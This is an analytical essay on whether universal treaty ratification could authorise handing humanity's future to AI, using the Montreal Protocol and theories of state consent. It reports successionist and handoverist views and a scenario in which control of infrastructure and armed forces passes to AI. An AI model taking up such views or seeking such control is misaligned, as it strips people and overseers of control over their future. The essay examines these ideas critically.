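# Unanimous state consent and universal treaty ratification as authority for handing the future to AI

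## What it would mean for every state to agree to a handover to AI

A handover to AI is a decision, meant to be permanent, to let AI systems rather than humans direct humanity's long-term future. Some people who build or study AI expect such a decision, and some hope for it. It would affect every living person and all later generations, and no group could opt out. The most inclusive instrument that international politics now has for authorizing it is a treaty ratified by every state, meaning that each has formally bound itself. Such treaties are rare, but the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is one. If every state ratified a treaty permitting a handover, would the handover be legitimate?

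A handover to AI would be permanent, unlike the delegation that governments already practise. Legislatures leave interest rates to central banks and constitutional disputes to courts, but they can watch how these bodies perform and take the power back. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that such delegation stops working once the agent understands its principal far better than the principal understands the agent, because the principal can no longer judge the agent's work. States that ratified a handover would consent once, with no realistic chance to change their minds.

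### Who wants a handover, and who they think should decide

Successionists believe that AI is humanity's rightful heir and should inherit the world, even if humans die out as a result. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organises meetings about a "Worthy Successor", his term for an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Sigal Samuel attended one at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025 and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did people from think tanks that shape American AI policy. Faggella asked the audience to picture consciousness as a flame, and humanity as a torch that may not be its best carrier. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to stay a tool. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country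 where most people disagreed with Carson.

It is unclear how many people hold this view. Samuel thinks it is no longer a fringe position. The writer Ruxandra Teslo, reporting on her first weeks among AI researchers in San Francisco in *Handing over humanity* (2026), thinks it is neither popular nor common. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects to the label, arguing that it hides a larger group who reject succession by AI but still want "posthumans", people who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds, to displace the biological species. For the question of authority, the number of supporters matters less than the form of the argument. Faggella argues that AI might carry more value than humans can, but someone could accept that and still not know who may hand over the future on everyone else's behalf.

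A milder position, handoverism, seems to have more adherents. According to the essayist Scott Alexander, as reported by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, handoverists differ in that they keep human interests first. They think that aligned AIs (AIs whose aims reliably match what people want of them) might serve those interests best from positions of control. Alexander finds this plausible. In the version that Teslo takes him to favour, people first satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned and then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. Parekh also reports Teslo's estimate that some form of the view is held by 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the companies, and by a higher share of those in core roles inside them. The estimate is her impression from conversations, not a survey result. Teslo also objects that she cannot see what part the consent of most of humanity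 would play.

OpenAI has addressed consent several times, always in general terms. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) said that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems must have "strong public oversight". According to Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*, a Romanian report on the same text, OpenAI's leaders wanted people around the world to decide the limits and defaults of AI systems democratically, but admitted that they did not yet know how to design the mechanism. By September 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company was writing that any move to fully autonomous self-improvement by AI must depend on "informed democratic choices". Two months later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* rejected a handover outright, saying that the company would rather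 never build superintelligence than surrender human control. It left the question of how far such systems should exceed human intelligence to "society", which cannot negotiate or sign an agreement. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that most AI companies know that people do not want a handover, have no better plan, and talk of "doing something democratic" in the hope that an answer will turn up.

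Control could also pass to AI without anyone deciding that it should. *The Silent Consensus*, an essay OpenAI published as its writer's personal view, describes a hypothetical firm whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than any human could. If human managers only slow such a firm down, its owners have every reason to let the AI systems run it, and if the same thing happens across the economy, human primacy ends through competition. Ratification could authorise a handover only if governments still had enough control to choose one.

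Opponents of a rush to superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks) face the same gap. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, launched a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can proceed safely and keep control, and until there is "strong public buy-in" (full text in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from the left and right, had signed when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* covered the statement. Rost later put the count above 133,000.

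The text does not specify whose buy-in counts, how it would be measured, or who would declare that the public had given it. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* cites the organisers' poll, in which 64 per cent agreed with the statement and 5 per cent preferred the status quo. The poll is evidence of support for a ban, but it does not show what would count as support for ending one. One signatory, explaining the decision to sign in *The perpetual technological cage*, reads the condition as a "global consensus", because everyone would share the risks of superintelligence while only some would enjoy the gains. Rost reports a related argument that building superintelligence without the explicit consent of humanity as a whole is an impermissible imposition.

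Ratification by every state would at least give a definite answer to the question of whose consent is needed, but none of these writers proposes it. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario built around an international deal to delay superintelligence, comes closest. According to the summary in ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, the United States and China reach agreement in the scenario in 2029, and most countries, though not all, join a consortium by 2030. From 2040, with safety established, the parties relax the limits and pass control of infrastructure and the armed forces to AI. The AI Futures Project recommends the deal but presents the later events as a forecast of its effects. Arguments about universal consent therefore have to come from elsewhere, chiefly from writing on state consent in international law and from experience with climate and arms-control agreements.

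### From negotiation to entry into force

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets out the general rules for making treaties. Delegates with authority to represent their governments first negotiate a text and then adopt it, which settles the wording but does not bind any state. By default, adoption needs the agreement of all the states that took part in the drafting. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses another rule. States then sign the treaty. For most major treaties, signing signals that a state intends to proceed to ratification, and in the meantime its only obligation is to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

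Each government then seeks domestic approval for the text, under rules that vary widely. An American president needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present. A British government must normally lay the treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, during which either house can object. In some countries the ruler's own decision is enough. Once a government has the approval its constitution requires, it ratifies the treaty by depositing a formal document, often with the Secretary-General of the United Nations. A state that did not sign can usually accede later, a single step with the same legal effect as ratification.

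The last step is the treaty's entry into force, on the terms set in its text. Treaties commonly require a set number of ratifications, and then bind only the states that have joined. A treaty authorising a handover to AI could therefore enter into force with sixty parties, or with two. The handover would require universal ratification only if the drafters wrote that condition into the treaty.

Unanimous state consent is also a much stronger condition than the forms of agreement that people tend to mistake for it. Diplomats often adopt texts by consensus, meaning that no delegation formally objects. The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI this way in March 2024, and the resolution imposes no legal duties. In a vote, a majority can adopt a text over open opposition. In 1996 India blocked consensus on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the Geneva body that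 had negotiated it. Supporters then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The treaty has still not entered into force, because it requires ratification by 44 named states and several of them have never ratified it.

### Legitimacy, legality and outcome

If every state ratified a treaty handing the future to AI, the handover would have a strong claim to legality, meaning validity under existing law. The treaty would still be void if it conflicted with a peremptory norm, one of the few rules that states cannot set aside by agreement, such as the bans on genocide and slavery. Legitimacy, the moral right to decide for others, is a separate question, and so is whether the decision turns out well.

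The Berlin Conference of 1884–85 shows that states can make a legally valid agreement without having the right to decide for the people it affects. Delegates of fourteen states agreed on rules for trade in the Congo basin and for new claims to the African coast. Their agreement was valid under international law as those states understood it. But no African people were represented, and hardly anyone would now say that the delegates had a right to settle such things for them. King Leopold II of Belgium went on to run a murderous regime in the Congo. Had he governed gently, the Congolese would have had far better lives, but he would still have had no right to rule them.

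The same gap exists with AI, except that the promised outcome is very good. Klein illustrates it with a thought experiment in *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, a New York Times essay in Bulgarian translation. Americans can press a red button that makes China the supreme power, so far ahead that they can barely follow what happens at the frontier. In return they become richer than ever, with new medicines, cheap energy and no need to work, but they can never take back control. Someone could believe the riches would arrive and still hesitate to press the button.

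Rost draws on the philosopher David Estlund, who calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer from someone's superior knowledge that they have the authority to command. An AI that reliably made better policy than any parliament would have shown expertise, but whether it had a right to govern would remain an open question. Consent seems a good candidate for supplying that right, if anything can, which is why ratification deserves attention. But the Berlin delegates also consented, and they had no standing to do so for the people concerned. Even if every state joined a treaty, it would be harder to say whether any people had been left out.

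### Prohibiting, authorising and lifting

A treaty might affect a handover in three ways. A prohibition treaty forbids a handover, or forbids the superintelligent systems that would make it possible. An authorising treaty permits a handover. A lifting decision, made by the parties to a prohibition treaty, relaxes or ends the ban.

A state that stays out of a prohibition can keep building, which endangers the states that stopped. Rejecting an authorising treaty endangers nobody, but the state that rejects it will still live under the handover if the others go ahead. No treaty now forbids a handover, and international law generally presumes that states may do what no rule forbids, so an authorising treaty concluded today would remove no explicit ban. However, a handover that some states forced on others would conflict with the rules that protect states' independence. The treaty's main use would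 be to show that those affected had agreed, and how well it could show this is disputed.

The decision to lift a ban on superintelligence is easy to overlook, but it may be the real choice. The October 2025 statement in effect proposes a ban with two conditions for lifting it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, likewise propose a halt that lasts until development can proceed safely. They want as many countries as possible to join, but they would start with a governing council of two members, the United States and China, and require only a few parties to agree to modifications, so that the rules can change quickly. Nearly every state could then be a party to the ban while a handful decided when it ended. Drafters can also make a ban hard to undo. The 1991 environmental protocol to the Antarctic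 Treaty prohibits mining, and until 2048 only unanimous agreement among the states with decision-making rights under the treaty can change that. In either case, ending a ban on superintelligence would only permit states to build it. Letting it direct the human future would be a further step that the parties might never have voted on.

There are four competing views on whether universal ratification would be enough to authorise a handover to AI. The most permissive is that it would, because international law treats states as speaking for their populations, so if all of them agree there is nobody left to ask. Others reply that unanimity was never needed, since a sound process or a sufficiently good ruler could have authority without it, and one government's refusal should not decide the matter for everyone else. More sceptical critics hold that even unanimous ratification would fall short,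 because governments, many of them unelected, cannot consent to something of this kind on behalf of their peoples. The most demanding view is that no one alive can authorise a permanent handover by any means, because it would bind all later generations, who cannot be asked.

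## How the Montreal Protocol came to be ratified by every state

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty under which states phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs the sun's most dangerous ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. Anyone who wants universal ratification to authorise a handover to AI needs some reason to think that all states can ratify the same treaty. The Protocol is the best reason available, but its value as a precedent depends on how states came to ratify it.

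### From 55 states to 197

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could reach the stratosphere and break down ozone there, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments responded with the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed them to research and cooperation, and two years later with the Protocol, which added binding limits (IISD, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 2025).

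The conference that settled the text lasted three days. The UN Environment Programme's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987) records that 55 states took part and that they adopted the Protocol on 16 September 1987. The United Nations' *Protocole de Montréal relatif à des substances qui appauvrissent la couche d'ozone* lists 46 signatories. By the end of 1988, 29 states and the European Economic Community had ratified, based on the ratification dates on InforMEA, a UN portal for environmental treaties. The Protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989.

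The other states joined over the next two decades. About half of today's parties had joined by the end of 1992 and about three-quarters by the end of 1994, judging by the yearly totals in *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, an entry in LegaCarta's database of trade-related treaties. Andorra, San Marino and Timor-Leste did not join until 2009. Timor-Leste acceded on 16 September, exactly 22 years after the adoption of the text. The treaty's secretariat then announced, on its page *Treaties and Decisions*, that the Protocol and the Vienna Convention were the first treaties in UN history to achieve universal ratification.

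The Protocol now has 198 parties, consisting of 197 states and the European Union. South Sudan joined in 2012, soon after its independence, and the State of Palestine in 2019. Four of the 197 states are not members of the United Nations: Palestine, the Holy See, the Cook Islands and Niue. New Zealand excluded the Cook Islands and Niue when it ratified in 1988, and both joined separately in 2003. Taiwan, with more than 20 million people, is not a party, because most governments do not recognise it as a state. What counts as "every state" therefore depends partly on diplomatic recognition. The ratifications also differ greatly in significance. The Holy See, which has no chemical industry to restrict, described its accession in 2008 as moral support.

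### What brought states in

The drafters first had to make sure that the treaty would start with the largest consumers of the substances it controlled. Under Article 16 it could enter into force only after at least eleven ratifications, from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption of those substances in 1986. This prevented a group of small states from launching a treaty that did nothing for the ozone layer. It also meant that only a party or bloc with more than a third of world consumption could block the treaty alone, and the European Community was an obvious candidate. Speaking for the Community at the conference, the Danish delegate promised that all its members would sign the Protocol and ratify the Vienna Convention in time for the Protocol to enter into force on schedule.

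Once the treaty was in force, Article 4 made it costly to stay outside. In the original wording, reproduced in UNEP's *Article 4*, the pressure came in stages:

- Within a year, each party had to ban imports of the controlled substances from states that had not joined.
- Within three years, the parties had to draw up a list of products containing the substances, and those that accepted the list then had to ban imports of these products from non-parties.
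- Within five years, they had to decide whether they could also restrict goods made with the substances but no longer containing them. Electronics makers, for instance, used CFCs to clean components.

Article 3 also discouraged exports to non-parties. The Protocol defines a country's consumption as its production plus its imports minus its exports. From 1993, a country could no longer subtract exports to non-parties, so they counted against its own allowance. The parties later replaced this deterrent with a full ban on such exports.

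Each country that joined the protocol reduced the trade open to those outside it. A non-party that made refrigerators lost a market when a customer joined, and one that imported CFCs lost a supplier. South Korea, a major exporter of electronics, took part in the 1987 conference but did not join until February 1992, and writers on the trade measures often cite it as a country that joined because of the bans. LegaCarta's yearly count of new parties peaks at 33 in 1993, when the main export ban took effect. By then, however, developing countries could also receive money for joining, and the break-up of the Soviet bloc had created new states, so the dates alone don't show how much of the increase was due to the trade measures.

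Article 4 also contained an exception that let a non-party go on trading if a meeting of the parties found that it complied fully with the limits and had reported its data. The drafters cared about what a state did with the chemicals, and they were willing to do without its ratification if it behaved as a party would. A treaty meant to authorise a handover to AI could not make such an exception, because the ratification itself is supposed to justify the handover.

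Developing countries objected that industrialised countries had emitted almost all the CFCs in the atmosphere, and they wanted the same cheap refrigeration for their own development. Article 5 therefore gave a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year ten extra years to meet each limit, provided it stayed below that figure in the meantime. This was generous, and it let very populous countries increase their use a great deal. China, with about 1.1 billion people, could have used some 330,000 tonnes a year, more than a quarter of world use in the mid-1980s.

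The original protocol committed its parties to "facilitate" aid and access to new technology for developing countries, but it set no amounts and created no fund. China took part in the Montreal conference and India attended only as an observer, and neither signed. Both wanted firm commitments on finance and technology before they gave up chemicals as useful as CFCs. If they had expanded their CFC use freely, they could have cancelled out much of the cuts made by other states.

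The parties conceded in London in June 1990. They created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrialised countries pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals, and gave both groups equal numbers of seats on its governing committee. The first budget was $160 million over three years, with up to $80 million more if further countries joined. Negotiators intended the additional money mainly for China and India. The parties also rewrote Article 5. The consolidated text, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), states that developing countries' ability to meet their obligations "will depend upon" effective financial cooperation and technology transfer. A country that cannot comply because the support was inadequate may notify the secretariat, and the parties may not begin non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met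 to consider the problem.

China acceded on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992. Both accepted the London changes along with the original text. They joined as developing countries, which entitled them to the ten-year delay and to support from the Fund. The Fund has since supported more than 10,000 projects worth over $4.2 billion, according to IISD. The wider dispute over vetoes includes the separate question of whether a state's consent is valid when others obtain it through trade bans and payments.

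Donors have recently become less generous. The Fund had a record $965 million for 2024–2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). For 2027–2029 the parties agreed on $695 million, and allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports that only $360 million of this is new money. The Protocol's expert panel had estimated that $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion was needed, according to an earlier allAfrica article under the same heading. Since developing countries tied their obligations to this support, the shortfall could cause legal as well as practical problems.

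### Binding states that vote against

A state that ratified the Protocol in 1988 agreed to halve its consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. By the end of 1993, without ratifying anything further, the same state was legally required to stop consuming them from January 1996, except for uses that the parties agreed were essential.

Article 2(9) lets the parties "adjust" the limits on any substance that the Protocol already controls, after reviewing the scientific, technical and economic evidence. They must first try to reach consensus. If they cannot, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting can decide, and the decision binds every party, including those that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after the official notification. The 1993 *Montreal Protocol Handbook* describes the 1992 Copenhagen adjustments as binding on all parties.

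The 1987 rule, given in UNEP's *Article 2*, required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, which favoured the industrialised countries. The London changes replaced this with a requirement that the two-thirds include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. Neither group can now impose a tighter limit on the other, but no single state has a veto.

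The parties have always adopted adjustments by consensus, so the rule has not yet bound a state that voted no. It still affects the bargaining, because a lone objector knows that the others could proceed without it. A defender of state consent can correctly point out that each state accepted the voting rule when it ratified, but the state agreed only to a procedure, not to each adjustment made under it. The Protocol limits the risk to an outvoted state by restricting Article 2(9) to the listed chemicals and by allowing withdrawal. A state can withdraw with a year's notice once it has carried its obligations for four years, though none has done so.

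To control a new chemical, or to change the rest of the treaty, the parties instead adopt an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. At the London meeting, they tightened the limits on the original CFCs and halons (gases used in fire extinguishers) by adjustment, and added carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and further CFCs by amendment.

States can take a long time to ratify amendments, even when they raise no objection. Albania joined the Protocol in 1999 but accepted the London Amendment only in 2006, and Angola, a party since 2000, accepted it in 2011, according to the entry *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. The first four amendments date from between 1990 and 1999, but not every party had ratified all four until Mauritania accepted the last of them in December 2014,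 as UNEP's *Montreal Protocol Celebrates Landmark Achievement with Universal Ratification of All Amendments* (2014) records. Trade again gave states a reason to catch up, because under UNEP's *Article 4* in its present form, a state that has not accepted the controls on a substance counts as a non-party for trade in that substance.

### The Kigali Amendment

The parties adopted the fifth amendment in Kigali in October 2016, but not every state has ratified it yet. It covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced earlier refrigerants. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Most developing countries must cut their use to 20 per cent of a baseline by 2045. A second group, which includes India, Pakistan and several Gulf states, negotiated a later start and must cut to 15 per cent by 2047.

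In late 2024, when 160 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, the head of the secretariat urged the rest to join by its tenth anniversary in October 2026, according to UNEP. UNEP's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025) recorded 169 ratifications. In November 2026, allAfrica reported that 176 of the 198 parties had ratified. China, India and the United States have all ratified.

The missing parties include Afghanistan, Libya, Myanmar, Sudan, Ukraine and Yemen, whose governments have been dealing with war or its aftermath, and small states such as Monaco and Dominica, so they do not look like a bloc of objectors. They also include Timor-Leste, whose accession completed the Protocol's membership in 2009. In Tehran Times' *MOP38*, an Iranian official said that American and Israeli attacks on Iran's infrastructure had delayed its ratification. States are also under less pressure to hurry than in the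 early 1990s, because the ban on trading HFCs with non-parties does not begin until 2033.

These delays would be a serious problem if every state had to ratify before anything could happen. The Kigali Amendment, a fairly uncontroversial change to a popular treaty, would still not be in force after ten years. In fact it needed only twenty ratifications and has been in force since 2019.

### Non-compliance and the CFC-11 emissions

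The 1987 text left the parties to decide at their first meeting how to treat violations. The procedure they later developed relies more on negotiation than on punishment. A state can report another state or itself, and the secretariat can raise problems it finds in the data. An Implementation Committee of ten parties then looks for a solution, usually a plan with deadlines for returning to compliance, and reports to the full meeting. The meeting can offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the state's rights under the treaty, including rights to trade.

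Russia was the hardest early case. In 1995 it announced that it could not end CFC production by the 1996 deadline. The parties restricted its exports of the chemicals, foreign donors paid to close the factories, and production stopped in 2000.

Atmospheric measurements, rather than the reporting system, revealed the most serious known violation since then. Developing countries were due to stop making CFC-11, a gas used to blow insulating foam, by 2010, and reported production was close to zero. CFC-11 breaks down slowly, so scientists expected its concentration in the air to decline at a steady rate. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated from measurements at remote stations that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter.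 Old refrigerators and foam could not easily account for such a large increase, so the team suspected new production.

A year later, another group located much of the source. It combined wind models with readings from monitoring stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which lie downwind of eastern China. The group estimated that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That was 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase, but the stations could not detect emissions from much of the rest of the world. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already visited Chinese foam makers, several of whom admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap and worked well.

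China inspected foam factories, closed illegal production sites and prosecuted some of those responsible. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about the level of 2008–2012, and later measurements from the same region showed a matching fall in eastern China. The parties never formally found China in breach. Enforcement worked in this case mainly because outsiders could measure the gas and the Chinese government then chose to act against its own firms. Independent measurement remains important, since KT Press reports a similar gap today between declared emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of refrigerant manufacture, and estimates from atmospheric monitoring. IISD notes that the parties planned talks in November 2025 on illegal production and on gaps in the compliance procedure.

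### How far the precedent extends to a handover

The Protocol achieved much of its effect before it was universal. Industrialised countries had to end almost all consumption of CFCs by January 1996, when dozens of today's parties had still not joined. The treaty's authority over its parties never depended on universal ratification, and in 2008 nobody seriously argued that it lacked that authority because Andorra, San Marino and Timor-Leste were missing. Ratification became universal in 2009, after the treaty had operated for twenty years, largely because it worked and staying outside had become pointless.

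Someone who thinks that universal state consent can authorise a handover could reply that for those twenty years the Protocol bound only the states that had joined, so it did not need anyone else's agreement. A handover would bind everyone from the first day, so it would need everyone's agreement. This is a fair reply, but it means that Montreal shows at most that every state can end up in the same treaty, and is no precedent for universal consent as a source of authority.

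States probably also could not reach universal ratification of a handover to AI in the same way. Late joiners to the Protocol could watch it operate for years before they decided. If a handover needed every state's ratification first, no state could see how it went before deciding. If a treaty instead let the handover begin with thirty members and the others joined later, the handover would have begun without the universal consent that was supposed to authorise it.

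States also gave up much less. They stopped using a limited set of industrial chemicals, which chemists could replace with others that did the same jobs. According to IISD's history, the Protocol would not have worked without alternatives. A ministry could estimate the cost of converting its refrigerator factories, and the Fund could pay it. There is no obvious substitute to offer a country for its share of control over the future.

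The parties have also been able to correct their mistakes, including a fairly large one about HFCs. They first welcomed these chemicals as replacements for ozone-depleting refrigerants without considering their effect on the climate. The treaty requires a review of the controls at least every four years, and in 2016 the parties extended them to HFCs. If states discovered a comparable oversight after a permanent handover to AI, they would have no power left to correct it. They would also have lost the option to withdraw, which every party to the Protocol still has.

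The Protocol is a closer match for a treaty prohibiting superintelligence, which would also restrict a dangerous activity, could start with the states that matter most, and could use trade restrictions and payments to bring in the rest. The resemblance is limited, though, because weaker systems may not provide the capabilities developers want from superintelligence, whereas few people cared which gas their refrigerator used.

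## The view that consent by every state would be enough

The Montreal Protocol shows that every state can join one treaty, but its authority never depended on universal ratification. Anyone who thinks universal ratification could authorise a handover to AI therefore needs an argument for why consent would confer that authority. International lawyers, democratic theorists and economists have each developed arguments about consent for other purposes.

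Van Rooyen (2019), in *The Legitimacy of International Law*, distinguishes the claim that the consent of the states concerned is necessary for an international rule to be legitimate from the claim that it is sufficient. Much of the writing in favour of state consent defends only its necessity. People who think universal ratification would be enough to authorise handing the future to AI are claiming that consent is sufficient, which is harder to establish. Van Rooyen rejects this as a general claim, although he allows that consent may be sufficient when democratic states give it.

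### States as equals with no superior

Voluntarism is the doctrine that a state acquires international obligations only by agreeing to them. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, famously stated it in 1927. A French steamer, the *Lotus*, had collided with a Turkish ship, killing eight people, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch. France argued that Turkey had no right to. The court held that the rules binding on states "emanate from their own free will", found no accepted rule against the prosecution, and decided for Turkey. Some theorists still hold that only state consent can explain why international law binds, as Lefkowitz (2023) notes in *State Consent and the Legitimacy of International Law*.

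Applied to a handover, the argument runs as follows:

1. States are legally equal, and no authority stands above them.
2. A new rule can therefore bind a state only if that state agrees to it.
3. A state that freely agrees to an act cannot complain that the act wrongs it.
4. So if every state freely ratified a treaty permitting a handover, the treaty would bind them all, and a handover within its terms would wrong none of them.

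The second step makes consent necessary, and the third is meant to make it sufficient. International law supports the third. In 2001, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed its articles on state responsibility. Under these articles, an act generally does not wrong a state that has validly consented to it. For example, foreign troops who enter a country at its government's invitation are not invading it.

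The argument would give Tuvalu the same protection as China. It also doesn't depend on anyone's view of whether a handover would turn out well, which is useful because people disagree deeply about this. However, its conclusion is only about states. To conclude that a handover would wrong no person, a defender must add that each government speaks for everyone under its rule. The international rules on treaty validity rest on this assumption, but many critics deny that it is morally true.

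### The circularity objection

Suppose a state asks why it must keep a treaty it has ratified. The usual answer is *pacta sunt servanda*, the principle that agreements must be kept. If voluntarism applies to every rule, this principle binds the state only because the state agreed to it. But the state can then ask why it must keep that agreement, and the only answer is the principle itself.

A treaty cannot establish that treaties are binding, because it creates obligations only if treaties already bind. This applies to Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which provides that treaties bind their parties. France and the United States have never ratified the Convention, yet nobody thinks they are free to ignore the treaties they have ratified.

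The legal philosopher Liam Murphy concludes that voluntarism about "the very sources of international law is incoherent". The international lawyer Samantha Besson agrees in her reply to Murphy, *Law Beyond the State* (2017), that no state has consented to the principle that makes treaties a source of law.

Defenders can reply with a narrower and better version of the claim, which Murphy himself offers them. It takes the sources of law as given and holds only that no obligation arises under them without a state's consent. The Italian jurist Dionisio Anzilotti held a similar view in the early twentieth century. He treated *pacta sunt servanda*, the rule that agreements must be kept, as a postulate that lawyers must assume and cannot derive from any agreement. This is not circular, just as nobody thinks a promise is void because the person who made it never promised to keep promises.

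Murphy thinks the narrower version is coherent but no longer true. Customary law, which grows out of the general practice of states, binds new states that had no part in making it. International organisations can adopt rules that bind objecting members, and peremptory norms bind states that disagree with them. Besson answers that a state can escape a custom by objecting to it persistently, and that organisations draw their powers from treaties their members accepted. The second answer is weaker, because a state can agree to a procedure without agreeing to each result, as with the Montreal Protocol's adjustments. But this dispute matters little for a handover that every state has expressly ratified, because such a handover would not rely on any of these exceptions.

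Another reply is based on why consent matters. In *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime* (2015), the philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that requiring a state's consent protects its fundamental interests by giving it a voice in the arrangements that will regulate it and letting it pursue its own aims while cooperating with others. On this account, states have a duty to keep agreements because of the interests that agreements serve, so the duty does not need a prior agreement.

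This seems to answer the circularity objection, but it makes the authority of consent conditional. If consent matters because it protects a state's voice, it is unclear how much authority it has when a state uses it to give up that voice forever. Ordinary treaties do not raise this problem, partly because the parties can always end them by unanimous agreement. After a permanent handover, even a unanimous decision to end the treaty might have no effect.

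Besson also adopts the philosopher Joseph Raz's objection that people can consent to doing something wrong, and that their consent gives them no moral reason to do it. The delegates at the Berlin Conference gained no right over the Congo by agreeing with one another. Consent therefore cannot be the basic source of law's authority.

Lefkowitz reaches a similar conclusion by a different test. He thinks states have a duty to obey international law only if following it achieves justice better than following their own judgement would. On that view, ratification by every state might be good evidence for a handover treaty, or an expression of trust, but it could not give the treaty authority if following it led to less justice. Besson would still require the consent of democratic states, as an exception to the authority that international law would otherwise have. In her account, consent protects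 a state that refuses an obligation, but it doesn't give the states that agree a new right, which an authorising treaty would have to do.

### Christiano's case for fair state consent

Christiano's defence of state consent is probably the best one for someone who cares more about people than about states. He counts a way of making decisions as legitimate if it can give people a duty to comply whatever they think of the decision. A promise creates a similar duty, since someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch ought to turn up even if they have no other reason to go.

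Christiano starts from the premise that people should have an equal say in the institutions they live under. No international body answers directly to ordinary people, and none is likely to soon. States are by far the most important means of holding large-scale power to account, and some have developed ways of doing so over several centuries. He concludes that people can have a say in international decisions only through their states' power to agree or refuse.

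An alternative to unanimous consent is a majority vote, either by states or by the world's people. Christiano objects to giving each state one vote because Nauru, with some 12,000 people, would have as much voting power as India, with more than 1.4 billion, so individuals would not have equal power. He also objects that the majority could impose laws that did not fit a society's own legal and political system.

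Counting people instead of states would solve only the first problem. If China and Vietnam settled their treaties by a joint popular vote, Chinese voters would always outnumber Vietnamese ones. If the two countries had equal weight, individuals' votes would again count unequally, and Vietnamese voters could help impose laws on China. When each state must consent, its own institutions can work out how a new commitment fits with its existing laws.

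Consent also allows states to experiment. States often agree on an aim, such as ending severe poverty, but do not know how to achieve it. If they are free to join and leave agreements, different groups can try different methods. In *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake* (2016), Christiano argues that a state may therefore refuse an arrangement in good faith if it proposes a workable alternative.

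Existing practice falls well short of what he has in mind, and he attaches four conditions:

- The states must be highly representative of their people, which in full means that they must be reasonably democratic.
- Experts may help to make international rules, but only under constraints that keep them working for the aims of the states they serve.
- States must negotiate as equals, without force, fraud or the pressure that comes from large differences in economic and military power.
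- States may not refuse for just any reason when cooperation is needed for morally required aims, such as preventing environmental catastrophe.

States can rarely meet the condition that negotiation be fair. Christiano's main example is the founding of the World Trade Organization. All its members consented, but critics complained that rich countries' hard bargaining against poor ones had damaged the organisation's legitimacy. In his 2016 replies, he calls fair negotiation the most demanding part of his view and admits that states cannot fully achieve it, because bargaining power often depends on wealth. Open conferences and coalitions of poorer states can help. Besson likewise requires that consent be free, fair and informed.

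Negotiations over a handover would probably be more unequal than those over trade. A few countries have the companies and computing power to build the most advanced AI. Other governments would depend on them for information about what the systems could do, and might lose access to valuable technology if they refused to sign. The trade bans that helped bring states into the Montreal Protocol would also need defending under Christiano's standard, even though they were lawful.

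In *Democratic Legitimacy, International Institutions and Cosmopolitan Disaggregation*, Álvarez describes the model as a double aggregation of consent, from individuals to states and from states to international organisations. According to Christiano, Álvarez also objects that democracies are inherently biased towards their own citizens. This bias would matter less if every state had to agree, because nearly everyone is a citizen of a state that could refuse. Stateless people and the population of Taiwan would still have no one to refuse for them.

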